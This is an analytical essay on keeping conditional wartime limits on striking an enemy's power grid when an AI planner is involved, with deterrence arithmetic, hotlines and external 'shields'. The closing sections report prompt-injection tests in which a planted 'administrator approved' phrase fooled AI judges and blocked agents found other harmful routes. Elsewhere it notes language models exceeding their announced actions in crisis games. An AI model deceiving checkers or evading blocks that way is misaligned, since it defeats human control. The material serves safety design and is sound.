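States have mostly written the laws of war one subject at a time, with separate rules for prisoners, chemical weapons, cultural property and so on. A can likewise separate its conditional limits by subject, so that an enemy violation of one does not lift the others.

Suppose A has five limits, and each has a 10 percent chance per month of being lifted after a disputed incident. If the limits are separate and the incidents independent, each limit has a 53 percent chance of lasting six months. If any incident lifts all five, that chance falls to 4 percent. When limits are linked in this way, the rule that is easiest to break determines how long the others last. For example, if the limit on chemical weapons were linked to the protection of civilians, a breach of the weakest rule in Morrow's data could lift the strongest.

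In Morrow's formal model, as in the linked version, one use of a banned strategy makes every banned strategy available. In the wars that Morrow studied, however, retaliation seldom spread from one subject to another. Separate treaties may help explain this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that they do, because answering a violation in kind may just be the most obvious response.

In a talk on escalation management, Peczeli (2025) warned that escalation can spread sideways into other theaters and domains, that firebreaks are diminishing, and that attempts to keep escalation within one theater or domain are unlikely to succeed. If that is right, A's caps will confine A's planner to the grid but will not confine B. They would still prevent A's own false findings from spreading.

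### An enemy with little to lose

B can exploit a rule of matching in kind by violating the limit that protects it least. Earlier fighting may have destroyed most of B's grid, or B may have replaced it with thousands of rooftop panels and small generators. B might then lose only 1 point from A's response, instead of 3, while still gaining 2 from a strike on A's grid. B can also exploit the regional cap. If B strikes A's northern province and the facing region of B has no working substations left, A has nothing to hit in response.

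Kreps and Schneider describe a similar imbalance in cyber conflict. The United States depends far more on digital systems than North Korea does, so it may be unable to inflict proportional damage through cyberattacks.

Winning can also make an enemy hard to hurt. In Morrow's model, if both sides have kept the rules early in a war, the side close to victory is more likely to break them first than the side close to defeat. Winning one more battle may end the war before the loser can retaliate. A should therefore not assume that B will keep its limits just because B is ahead.

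A's staff can check for this weakness by regularly estimating the losses the permitted response would inflict on B. If those losses have fallen below B's likely gain, the threat no longer deters B, and A should strengthen its defenses and repair stocks before B acts. A could also widen the regional cap in advance.

Responses outside the limit may help less than they seem to. RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* recommends that governments consider economic, diplomatic and covert measures alongside proportionate responses to hostile acts below the threshold of war. But in an open war, A has probably imposed most of its sanctions already. A could threaten military targets it never promised to spare, but it will attack those anyway if they are worth attacking. A threat puts more pressure on B only if A is holding back from a target that B values.

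### Agreeing on equivalent responses in advance

A and B could solve part of this problem by agreeing on a list of equivalent targets before an incident, when neither knows which of them will use it. For example, they might allow either side to answer the loss of a substation by destroying one military fuel depot if no comparable substation is available. If B refused to negotiate, A could still publish its own list, so that B would at least know which targets A treats as equivalent.

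Every entry on the list weakens the barrier between categories. If a fuel depot is equivalent to a substation and a port is equivalent to a fuel depot, two responses can lead from a transformer fire to an attack on a port. Each entry also gives the planner more places to search for a violation. At the earlier false alarm rate of 1 percent, two ambiguous port incidents a month have about a 2 percent chance of producing a false finding that opens B's ports to attack. If grid violations can also open the ports, the 100 harmless grid incidents raise that chance to about 64 percent.

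To limit this damage, A should restrict the list to lawful military targets and use it only when the detector's staff certify that no adequate response in kind exists. The agreement should state that an equivalent response never counts as a new violation and cannot justify another substitution. Otherwise, B could treat the destroyed depot as a breach of a separate limit on fuel.

An exchange rate adds another source of error. If the rate and the estimates of the harm A suffered and the harm it will cause may each be wrong by 25 percent, the cap is 51 percent, down from 64 percent without the rate. That makes a substitute a weak deterrent unless B values the listed target much more than its remaining substations. B could weaken it further by emptying its fuel depots before attacking the grid. For most limits, A would do better to keep the categories separate and accept that B will sometimes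 suffer too little harm for a violation.

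## Warnings, announcements and admissions of error

A government that publishes a list of equivalent targets tells the enemy how its planner will behave. It can make other such statements before, during and after a dispute. The table lists the five that matter most for A's limit on attacking B's grid.

| When A speaks | What A might say | What B can infer | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
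| Before any incident | We will leave your power grid alone while you leave ours alone. | A is sparing the grid on purpose, and an attack would end that | A is short of missiles |
| After a suspected violation | We think you hit our substation on Tuesday. Explain by Friday. | A noticed the strike but has not decided what to do | A will tolerate such strikes |
| At a release | We will destroy one substation because you destroyed one of ours. | The cause and size of the response | A has begun a campaign against the whole grid |
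| After its own accident | Our missile was aimed at the barracks. | A still considers itself bound by the limit | A has broken the limit deliberately |
| During a release | We will stop once you leave our grid alone for three nights. | What B has to do | The limit has gone for good |

The law already requires some of this before a reprisal, but A has practical reasons to do it even when its limit is only policy. For example, a warning can produce evidence. In the earlier case of the substation next to a barracks, A put the chance of a violation at 42 percent. Suppose A now asks B for the missile's flight data, and thinks B would provide it 70 percent of the time if innocent and 20 percent if guilty. Receiving the data would lower the chance of a violation to 17 percent, and a refusal would raise it to 66 percent. But if B learns that sharing data calms A, it may start forging the data after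 deliberate attacks. Once a guilty B supplies data as often as an innocent one, A learns nothing from either response.

A can lose surprise by announcing a release, because B may move air defenses to the likely target. A can keep most of the surprise by announcing the cause, the kind of target and the number of strikes beforehand, and naming the site only afterward.

### Limits that both sides can recognize

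In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued that enemies can settle on a limit without negotiating one, because each side has to guess which rule the other expects and so both tend to choose one that stands out. The rule must therefore differ from the alternatives in kind and not only in degree.

Poison gas in the Second World War is his main example. "No gas" was simple and unambiguous, whereas "some gas" would have left open how much, where and in what circumstances. A rule allowing gas only for defending forces, or only against soldiers, might have made sense, but neither side could have counted on the other to choose the same rule. Similarly, the combatants in the Korean War could recognize a river, a coastline and the difference between atomic and other weapons. A limit on the size of atomic weapons would have been much harder to maintain without talks.

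"No attacks on power stations, substations or transmission lines" is a rule of this kind, but "No blackout longer than six hours" is not, because B would have to guess how A counted the hours. By Schelling's reasoning, giving each class of target its own rule, as A's lawyers would want, also has a drawback. B may not know which substations A believes are feeding air-defense headquarters, so it could mistake a lawful strike on one of them for the end of the whole limit. A therefore has to explain more of its distinctions to B if it divides the grid more finely.

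Schelling was wary of retaliation in a different place or by a different method. An attack on a particular place suggests a boundary for the fighting. If the response comes somewhere else, the side it hits has difficulty seeing the new limits and may not find them in time. This is another argument for responding in kind.

A can propose a limit without B's consent. Schelling imagined two people on a plane, one of whom says that if they ever had to find each other on the ground, he would go to the highest hill. If they later parachute out and land apart, the other will go to the hill even if he hates climbing, because he knows his companion expects him to. A's published limit could work the same way even after B had publicly rejected it, as long as B offered no alternative limit.

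B may also have a reason to refuse any discussion. If A fears that an exchange over power stations would get out of control, it may hesitate to take other risks, such as sending its army across a river. An agreement that made the exchange safer would remove that fear. Schelling claimed only that his analysis showed where to look for the terms of a tacit agreement, and did not estimate how often enemies would reach one.

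### Making a statement believable

B has to decide whether to believe what A announces. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A government can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as a troop mobilization. It can also tie its hands by doing something that will hurt it later if it backs down, usually through criticism at home. A sinks costs by keeping 30 long-range missiles in reserve, and ties its hands by promising on television to answer any attack on the grid.

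In Fearon's model, leaders do not bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this also creates a greater risk of war. Under a conditional limit, the extra risk comes partly from false releases. The earlier threshold of 90 percent assumed that A loses 9 units from a false release and 1 from a missed violation. If, after the televised promise, the government loses another 2 units by holding back whenever the public believes that B attacked, the threshold for responding falls to 70 percent. The same finding of 87 percent that was too weak before the speech would then be strong enough.

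A's ministers could reduce this pressure by promising to investigate every attack and announce a decision within ten days, instead of promising a response. They would still be embarrassed if they did nothing, but they could find that a strike was an accident without embarrassment.

Later research complicates Fearon's two categories. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, shows that a state can bluff by mobilizing, because mobilization costs money but also improves the state's chances if war comes. A's missile reserve has the same two effects, so B should not treat it as proof that A will respond. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds costs that a state pays in installments and costs that it can later reduce. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of signal could improve credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they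 were low. Reiter (2025), in the introduction to a book on military commitments, argues that states in practice avoid tying their hands. If so, B should expect A's promises to contain a way out.

A statement can convey information even when making it requires no sacrifice. "Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy" (Trager 2010) models a threatened state that can arm, find allies or strike first, as well as give in or stand firm. When the state has these options, a diplomatic statement can change what it believes about its adversary's intentions. A warning about the grid might prompt B to move air defenses to its substations, which gives A a reason not to issue one lightly.

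These theories mostly concern A's willingness to respond. B must also believe that A will hold back, and that A's planner really contains the rule A has described. A will not let B inspect the software, since it could reveal targets and thresholds. A could offer some weaker forms of proof:

- A can leave valuable parts of B's grid alone night after night when it could easily hit them. This is costly and visible, though in Payne's games good conduct at low stakes was a poor guide to conduct at high stakes.
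- A can give a neutral state a sealed copy of the rule and have it opened after a response. This would prove that A wrote the rule before the incident, but not that the planner follows it. The neutral state must also count the copies, or A could deposit ten different rules and open the most convenient one.
- A can store the missiles that reach B's power stations under a separate national command. B's satellites may be able to confirm where the missiles are, whatever software A uses.

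A's statement may also be sincere but wrong, since language models in crisis games often went further than the actions they had announced. So A should base its promises on what its officials and separate software will enforce, not on the planner's description of itself.

Public promises about military AI can reveal little about how it will be controlled. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). An enemy could not tell from the pledge whether a person would approve each release or only the campaign as a whole.

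### An experiment with visible intentions

Accidents would do far less damage if A could make its intentions fully visible. *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015) tested this with the earlier Harvard game, in which the computer reversed one move in eight. In the new version, each player saw both the move the partner had chosen and the move the computer had then carried out.

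The researchers ran the game with two sets of payoffs. Cooperating gave the partner either 1.5 or 4 times what it cost the player. The table shows how often players cooperated in the last four games of each session.

| Version | Benefit 1.5 times the cost | Benefit 4 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, intentions hidden | 32% | 59% |
| Errors, intentions visible | 60% | 75% |
| No errors | 49% | 78% |

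When players could see their partners' intentions, cooperation returned to roughly the level of the games without errors. If a partner's intention differed from the outcome, players responded to the intention 82 percent of the time. They also used simpler strategies and did not become more lenient, presumably because they no longer had to give partners the benefit of the doubt. Reliable information about intentions can therefore partly replace forgiveness, with less risk of letting real attacks go unanswered.

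Some players still took outcomes into account. With the higher benefit, an estimated 19 percent forgave a partner who had tried to defect but had cooperated by accident. With the lower benefit, about 15 percent punished accidental defections even though they could see that the partner had meant to cooperate. Rand and colleagues suggest that these players may have disliked falling behind, or may have worried that the partner would expect to be misunderstood and start defecting. The second reason would also apply to A and B. If A admits to hitting a power station by mistake, B may believe the admission and still strike because it thinks A is already preparing for retaliation.

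The experiment supports sharing true information, but it does not test whether enemies would believe an admission, because the computer reported every intention accurately and players could not lie. The results are best read as an estimate of what honest, fully trusted admissions could achieve. That estimate may be too optimistic near the end of a war, since Rand and colleagues note that people pay more attention to outcomes in games with only one round.

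### Hotlines and incident agreements

An admission also has to reach the other side before that side responds. Schelling advised governments to settle in advance who would send and receive messages, on what authority, over which equipment and through which intermediaries, and who would take over if the war destroyed any of these. He warned that twelve hours' confusion over how to make contact might spoil the chance to keep a war limited.

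The best-known channel is the hotline for written messages that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the United States sent carrier aircraft toward it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership why the planes had been sent and that they would only investigate. Without that message, Soviet forces in the area might have mistaken the flight for an attack.

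The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules of conduct for the American and Soviet navies. Ships had to avoid collisions and could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's vessels. The two navies exchanged information about incidents through their naval attachés and met every year to review the agreement. The rules worked partly because a captain could see whether a gun was pointing at the ship, but it is much harder to see what an AI planner is preparing to do.

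Uncrewed systems have already exposed a gap in the agreement. On 14 March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it, destroying the drone. Shugart (2024) writes in *Uncrewed but Confident* that the fighter's conduct would have violated the agreement if the American aircraft had been crewed.

Several groups want to fill this gap. A 2021 report on military AI by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cited the 1972 agreement as a precedent. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) considered confidence-building measures between states that operate uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues that now is the time for an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, because military AI is useful enough to need rules but has not yet taken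 a fixed form. The research behind these proposals is at an early stage. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop, funded by its $100,000 grant to CNAS, where one participant thought people had spent more hours on such measures that day than in all the time before.

The United States and China made some progress on communication channels in 2026. In September, they agreed to set up a way to communicate about AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Military officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). In mid-November, disagreements within the US administration were slowing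 the memorandum, according to Церковный's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), a Russian article that cites the South China Morning Post. The two militaries met again in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and reviewed how they had applied their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

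These arrangements are between states at peace, and a government can close a channel in anger just when it needs one. In October 2026, the Philippine defense secretary suspended direct military communication with China. China Military Online's *Philippine armed forces back suspension of direct communication with China* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports that the Chinese embassy warned this would leave less room for crisis management. The warning is reasonable, although China is a party to the dispute.

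Because A and B would already be at war, they would probably need a neutral intermediary to communicate, as Britain and Germany did when Switzerland proposed a time for unshackling their prisoners. They would also need a way to authenticate messages. Otherwise, a third state could send B a forged announcement that A had lifted its limit. A's planner should not be able to send messages to B itself, because it might gain from sending a provocative one.

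### How much of the trigger to publish

A published threshold shows B how much it can do without drawing a response. Suppose A tolerates two attacks on its grid in a month and responds to the third. B gains 2 points from each attack, but if A responds, B eventually loses 3 points for every attack that month. If A publishes this rule, B will attack twice and then stop, gaining 4 points without a response.

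Now suppose B knows only that A will respond to the first, second, third, fourth or fifth attack, with equal probability. The first attack carries a one-in-five chance of a 3-point loss, so B expects to gain 1.4 points from it. If A does not respond, a second attack carries a one-in-four chance of a 6-point loss, so B expects to gain 0.5. A third attack carries a one-in-three chance of a 9-point loss, so B expects a net loss from it and stops. Over the month, B expects to gain 1.8 points instead of 4.

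Secrecy therefore cuts B's gain by more than half, but attacking is still worthwhile for B. Secrecy helps this much only if A responds to the earlier attacks as well as the latest one. If B lost only 3 points in total from the response, it could attack up to four times and expect to gain 3.2 points, not much less than under the published rule.

The case for full clarity is that secrecy can lead to mistakes. B cannot keep its militias and junior commanders within a boundary that it does not know. When A responds, B cannot check that A followed a rule, so B's planner may record the response as an unprovoked attack and begin a cascade. B may also steal the threshold without A's knowledge. It could then exploit the rule as if A had published it, while A continues to rely on B's uncertainty.

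Schelling's distinction between kind and degree suggests a compromise. A can publish which targets the limit protects, that only deliberate attacks count, the bounds on any response and what B must do to restore the limit. B needs this information to keep the limit and to recognize a response as such. A can keep private the required probability, the number of attacks it will tolerate and the sensors it relies on, since these details mainly help an enemy who wants to get as close as possible to the trigger.

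This leaves B's honest commanders somewhat unsure about accidents. A can reduce that uncertainty by warning B after each suspected violation. The private part of the rule still has to be exact within A's government, because a vague trigger would let A's planner choose the interpretation that suited its campaign. Whatever A publishes also has to be true. If A says it never responds to accidents and then does, B will have less reason to believe A's next statement.

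### False apologies

If A forgives accidents, B can attack on purpose and then apologize as if it had been an accident. Suppose a deliberate strike gains B 2 points, B loses 3 points if A responds, and A believes 60 percent of false apologies. A then responds only 40 percent of the time, so B's expected loss is 1.2 points and it gains 0.8 points on average by striking and lying about it.

A could refuse an apology unless B also compensated it. If the compensation took 1 point from B, the expected loss from a false apology would rise to 2.2 points, and B would no longer gain by lying. An honest B would also lose the point, but it would lose more in a cascade. Enemies are unlikely to send each other money during a war, but B could deliver a spare transformer through a neutral state, guarantee the safety of A's repair crews, or stop using the faulty type of missile near A's power stations until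 B's engineers had fixed the fault. The last of these would also make another accident less likely.

Compensation can restore relations without proving what happened. Israel apologized for the attack on the *Liberty*, called it a case of mistaken identity and eventually paid about $13 million. The American government accepted the apology, but many survivors never believed the attack was a mistake.

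Shared data offers a more direct check. B could release the missile's flight record, the target coordinates and the maintenance history, or show them only to a neutral inspector if publishing them would reveal too much about the weapon. B could also give the inspector a sealed target list before each raid, which would make later forgery harder. After a claimed accident, the inspector would open the list and see whether the barracks was on it. B could still cheat by listing a barracks whenever it meant to hit the substation next door, but it would have to plan each lie before the raid.

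A can look for such lies in the pattern of B's accidents. Missiles that miss a barracks by chance should land in fields and streets as well as on transformers. If nearly all of B's errors hit the grid, A has reason to doubt its apologies. Frequent apologies are also a reason for doubt. If accidents happen on 1 percent of nights, the chance of five or more in 100 nights is about 0.3 percent. This assumes that accidents are independent, but a faulty batch of missiles could cause five in a week, so A should ask for the batch numbers before it concludes that B is lying.

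Even honest governments have reasons not to admit an error, since an admission can embarrass ministers, reveal a weakness in a weapon and give the enemy a grievance to publicize. A is more likely to admit a stray strike on B's grid in time if its procedure requires the detector's staff to send any report of one straight to ministers, with a deadline for deciding whether to issue an attached draft admission. B can encourage this by treating a prompt admission better than one made after the wreckage has shown whose missile it was.

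## Combining the safeguards against a capable adversary

An admission of error protects A only if B waits long enough to check it, and B can safely wait only if it will still be able to respond to a real attack. The safeguards depend on one another in many such ways, so a government has to combine them into one procedure and work out how they work together.

### A procedure with six states

A's procedure could have six states, with software outside the planner keeping track of the current one.

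| State | May A strike B's grid? | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Limit held | No | A detector reports a possible attack on A's grid, which opens an inquiry |
| Incident under inquiry | No | Two independent detectors report an attack and the detector's staff put the chance of a deliberate violation at 85% or more, which leads to a warning. Otherwise A returns to "limit held" |
| Warning issued | No | After 48 hours the estimate is still at least 85% and ministers approve a response. Otherwise A returns to "limit held" |
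| Narrow release authorized | Yes, within the scope caps | A uses up its allowance, B leaves A's grid alone for three nights after the release starts, or seven days pass |
| Cooldown | No | Three days pass. A new report opens an inquiry immediately |
| Limit restored | No | A announces the restoration and the detector's staff review the finding against later evidence, which returns A to "limit held" |

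The inquiry also applies the earlier exception for an attack by B that answers an error by A.

The planner may draft a response for ministers to consider, but no move between states depends on its judgment. The 85 percent threshold means A considers a false release between five and six times as harmful as a missed violation.

### A stray missile and a deliberate attack

The first cascade began when A's missile, aimed at a barracks, accidentally wrecked a power station in B. Suppose B uses the same procedure and both of its detectors wrongly report a deliberate attack. B's staff put the probability that the attack was deliberate at 87 percent, and B issues a warning. A's staff have already told ministers where the missile landed, so A admits the error and hands over the flight data. The earlier estimate was that 70 percent of innocent governments and 20 percent of guilty ones would share such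 data, so B lowers its probability to 65 percent and keeps its limit in place.

If B follows tit-for-tat instead and strikes A's grid the next night, A investigates and traces the strike to its own error. A then holds back, and the exchange ends after one response.

Now suppose B deliberately destroys a substation in A. Two days later, after both detectors have reported an attack, A issues a warning. B refuses to supply any data, which raises the probability from 87 to 95 percent. Ministers study the case during the 48 hours, and on the fourth night A destroys one substation in B. That uses up the allowance, so the cooldown begins. If B does nothing more, A restores the limit three days later. If B strikes again during the cooldown, A opens a new inquiry without waiting for the cooldown to end.

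### What each check adds and costs

The table shows what happens as A adds checks. Each detector has a 5 percent false alarm rate and catches 90 percent of real attacks. The officials approve one false request in five and nine true requests in ten. B gains 10 units from an attack and loses 12 if A responds.

| Checks | False releases per 1,000 harmless incidents | Real attacks answered | B's expected loss per attack |
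|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 50 | 90% | 10.8 |
| Two independent detectors | 2.5 | 81% | 9.7 |
| Two detectors and officials | 0.5 | 73% | 8.7 |

The checks nearly eliminate false releases. If B makes 20 attacks during the same period, only 26 percent of releases follow a real attack when A relies on one detector, compared with 97 percent when it uses all the checks. But A has to answer at least 83 percent of attacks to deter B, and its response rate falls below that once it adds the second detector.

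False alarms also weaken deterrence, because an enemy that expects punishment anyway has less reason to hold back. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who sees only unreliable signs of who attacked. An attacker weighs its gain against how much attacking raises its chance of punishment. Suppose something will damage A's grid tonight whether or not B attacks. With one detector, attacking raises B's chance of punishment from 5 to 90 percent, so the threat is worth 85 percent of 12, or 10.2 units. If the false alarm rate were 10 percent, the threat would be worth only 9.6 units and fail to deter B.

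In this model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence if nothing else changes. A's second detector almost eliminates false alarms, but it also misses real attacks, so the threat falls to 9.7 units.

A could restore deterrence without dropping a check. If each detector caught 97 percent of attacks, A would answer 85 percent of them after official review. Spare transformers and faster repairs could reduce B's gain below 8.7 units. A could also increase the loss its response inflicts on B from 12 units to 14, but a larger response makes a cascade more likely to grow.

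### Checks that share the same data

The figure of 0.5 false releases assumes that the checks fail independently, but AI detectors may not. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine language models from seven model families judged how the two sentences in each pair were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

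If two detectors had the same correlation, the chance that both raised a false alarm would be

0.05² + 0.39 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 2.1%

That is about 21 false findings per 1,000 harmless incidents instead of 2.5. The table carries the calculation through to the officials.

| How the checks fail | False findings by both detectors, per 1,000 | False releases after review, per 1,000 | Real attacks answered |
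|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2.5 | 0.5 | 73% |
| Detector errors correlated at 0.39 | 21 | 4.2 | 76% |
| Detectors always agree | 50 | 10 | 81% |
| Detectors always agree and officials approve everything | 50 | 50 | 90% |

In the last row, A has three checks but only the protection of one. The procedure still looks thorough because each release requires two confirmations and a signature. The correlation of 0.39 comes from a language task, so A would have to measure the correlation between its own detectors. It could run both detectors on 1,000 incidents known to be harmless and count how often they both raise a false alarm on the same incident.

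Buying better models might not help. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that the errors of more accurate models were more highly correlated, even across companies. On one set of questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses.

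*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that any body of information allows a best possible trade-off between false alarms and misses, and that no combination of judges using only that information can improve on it. Adding more analysts to the same data therefore helps only up to that limit, so A's second detector should use a different kind of evidence from the first.

A must also keep the two findings apart until officials see them. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes Chinese research on software that fuses readings from several missile sensors into one verdict. Fusion can reduce noise and keep a system working when one sensor fails. But it can also make it hard to trace a detection back to separate sensors, and a rule requiring two independent confirmations depends on being able to do that.

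### Safeguards that interfere with one another

A can easily end up more lenient than it intended, because several safeguards each leave some attacks unanswered. The detectors and officials already let 27 percent of attacks pass. If A also forgives one established violation in three, it answers only 49 percent. If a guilty B can instead escape one response in five by answering the warning with forged data, A answers 58 percent. Capping the scope of responses also makes A more lenient. If a full-strength response inflicts a loss of 12 units on B, a cap at 80 percent of full strength reduces the loss to 9.6, which would not deter B even if A answered every attack.

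A should therefore count everything that weakens its response toward a single total. When B's gain is 10 and the cost is 12, A can leave at most one attack in six unanswered, all causes combined. The full set of checks already leaves more than that unanswered, so A cannot deliberately forgive any attacks until it improves its detectors or reduces B's gain.

Delays also add up. Suppose the inquiry, the warning, the officials' review and a mandatory delay each take two days. If they run one after another, they postpone the response to the eighth night. If the last three overlap, as recommended earlier, A can respond on the fourth. In a long war, where the chance of another night is 99 percent, a government that answers 90 percent of attacks still deters B if it responds on the fourth night, but narrowly fails to if it responds on the eighth. If the chance of another night is only 90 percent,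 even a response on the next night comes too late to deter B.

A's warnings can reveal a secret threshold. B could stage attacks of different sizes and record which ones draw a warning. A can blur the pattern by also sending B routine questions about randomly chosen incidents below the threshold. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) gives some theoretical support for ambiguity, though its model doesn't address evidence thresholds. In some equilibria of the model, a defender does better by sending noisy signals about its ability to retaliate.

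Better evidence can even encourage attacks. Baliga and colleagues imagine that the United States discovers a piece of computer code that only North Korea uses. Finding the code in an attack proves that North Korea is responsible, but when the code is absent, the United States becomes less sure that North Korea is to blame and retaliates less often. In their numerical example, North Korea's rate of attack rises from one in four opportunities to one in three.

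The same could happen to A if it began intercepting some of B's orders and ministers came to expect an intercept in every case. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender deters better if it can commit to its responses in advance, though not by promising to retaliate more after every signal. A can apply this by fixing in writing what evidence is sufficient, so that ministers do not begin to require evidence from each new source.

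### Four kinds of opponent

The same procedure performs very differently against different opponents.

| Opponent | Chance that an incident leads to a release | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Errs | 0.05% per harmless incident | Detectors that share a fault |
| Probes | Up to 73% per attack, lower for small ones | Many attacks below the threshold |
| Wants war | 73% per attack | A's response serves its purpose |
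| Third party posing as B | Up to 73% per staged attack | A punishes B for something it did not do |

The procedure works best against an enemy whose violations are accidental. Most accidents end during the inquiry, and the warning gives B a chance to explain the others. Such an enemy also has good reason to cooperate with an inspector.

A probing enemy will look for whatever the procedure tolerates. Bloem and colleagues describe *k*-resilient controllers, which keep their guarantees through as many as *k* violated assumptions if a long enough quiet period follows. These controllers suit an enemy whose violations are occasional accidents. A prober that learned *k* could exploit the quiet periods, so A also needs the cumulative score described earlier and defenses that reduce the enemy's gain from each small attack. Even with full-sized attacks, this enemy still gains about 1.3 units each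 time at the 73 percent response rate.

Deterrence fails completely against a government that wants a wider war. Suppose B's leaders value each strike by A at 5 units because it rallies their public. An attack that would gain them 10 units without any response from A gains them 13.6 on average once A's possible response is included, and they would gain more if A responded more reliably. Ministers must therefore be free to refuse a response that the evidence justifies. The scope caps and cooldown stop B from using one incident to draw A into a campaign against the whole grid. But B can attack again, or begin such a campaign itself, and then A must rely on its air defenses and on attacks against military targets that the limit never covered.

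Ministers may struggle to recognize this enemy. It will probably ignore warnings and strike again after each cooldown, but so might a government that has lost control of its forces.

A third party that stages an attack to look like B's is the hardest opponent for the detectors. Two detectors that cannot tell a staged attack from a real one by B will both confirm it 81 percent of the time, and 73 percent of staged attacks lead to a false release after official review. This false release rate is far higher than the rate for harmless incidents, even though every detector is working normally. The warning is the most useful safeguard here because it gives an innocent B a chance to show that it launched nothing. If B can do so 70 percent of the time, the false release rate falls to 22 percent.

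Baliga and colleagues find that attackers prefer to imitate states that are already aggressive or whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute. Their example is the 2018 Winter Olympics, when, according to American authorities, Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses. Investigators can also blame the wrong state when nobody is imitating it. In 1998, American investigators initially blamed Iraq for intrusions into military networks by three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from.

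If B becomes more aggressive, A will suspect B more and everyone else less after any attack, so a third party can attack with less risk. A therefore has to consider who else might want to hit the grid when setting its evidence threshold for B.

### Enforcement outside the planner

A needs a way to stop forbidden strikes even if the planner proposes them. Computer scientists call one such device a shield, which *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as a logical component that monitors the environment and prevents actions that violate formally defined safety constraints. Some US fighter jets carry a comparable system. When it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it takes over, levels the wings and pulls up, needing no information about the pilot's mission.

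The separate software that holds A's list of forbidden targets could also serve as A's shield between the planner and the units that carry out its orders. For each proposed strike, the software would compare the coordinates with the list and check the procedure's state. During a release, it would also count the strikes and expected harm against A's allowance. Only the ministers' digital signatures could change the procedure's state to "narrow release authorized."

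Ray proves that the rules a gate of this kind can enforce are safety properties. Any violation of such a rule happens at a definite moment, so the gate can block the act that would cause it. Examples include a ban on striking reactors, a cap on a running total, and a ban on further action after someone revokes permission. A gate cannot enforce a promise that something will eventually happen, such as Ray's example of a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The gate cannot take back a payment once it has gone out, and it cannot make the confirmation arrive.

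"A must eventually return to restraint" is a liveness property, whereas "No strike on the grid after seven days" is a safety property. The expiry date lets software enforce the return to restraint by blocking any later strike, which a vague instruction to stop at the right time does not. Because the shield enforces the limit by blocking strikes, it has to act before a missile is launched.

The shield's guarantees all depend on its inputs. It can check coordinates exactly if the list is correct. It cannot guarantee that a strike will leave a hospital's power on, because predicting this requires a model of B's electrical network. It also cannot verify whether B attacked, so if the detectors and ministers wrongly find that B did, the shield will follow its rules and permit a strike that should not happen.

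Several researchers are trying to make shields work with uncertain information. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most methods assume the probabilities of each action's outcomes are known. It uses ranges of probabilities instead, so that the guarantee holds even in the worst case within those ranges. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) allows an action based on the probability that it is safe in the true situation. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) found in a case study that a shield designed for unreliable perception could make unsafe outcomes less likely than one that assumed perfect perception. But if the enemy changes its behavior, any range learned from past data can become too narrow.

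Shields can also leave a system with no permitted action. A's basic limit avoids this, because leaving B's grid alone is always allowed. The problem could return if A added conflicting rules, such as an order to bring every armed drone home and a ban on flying the only route back.

If an AI model does the checking, an attacker can try to deceive it. Ray took harmful instructions that AI judges were screening and added a short phrase suggesting that an administrator had already approved them. Eight of the 11 judges then missed significantly more of the instructions, by 20 to 60 percentage points. A planner's report containing the words "ministers have approved this target" might mislead an AI checker in the same way, though a digital signature is much harder to fake.

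Blocking one action can also change what a planner does next. Ray tested this with an AI agent that read data containing planted instructions. A strict gate reduced successful attacks from 45 in 949 runs to 4, but it blocked 78 percent of the agent's calls, and task completion fell from 25 to 18 percent. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For a more permissive gate, 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. A planner that cannot strike a substation may likewise find another harmful route to the same objective, such as attacking the railway that supplies a power station with coal.

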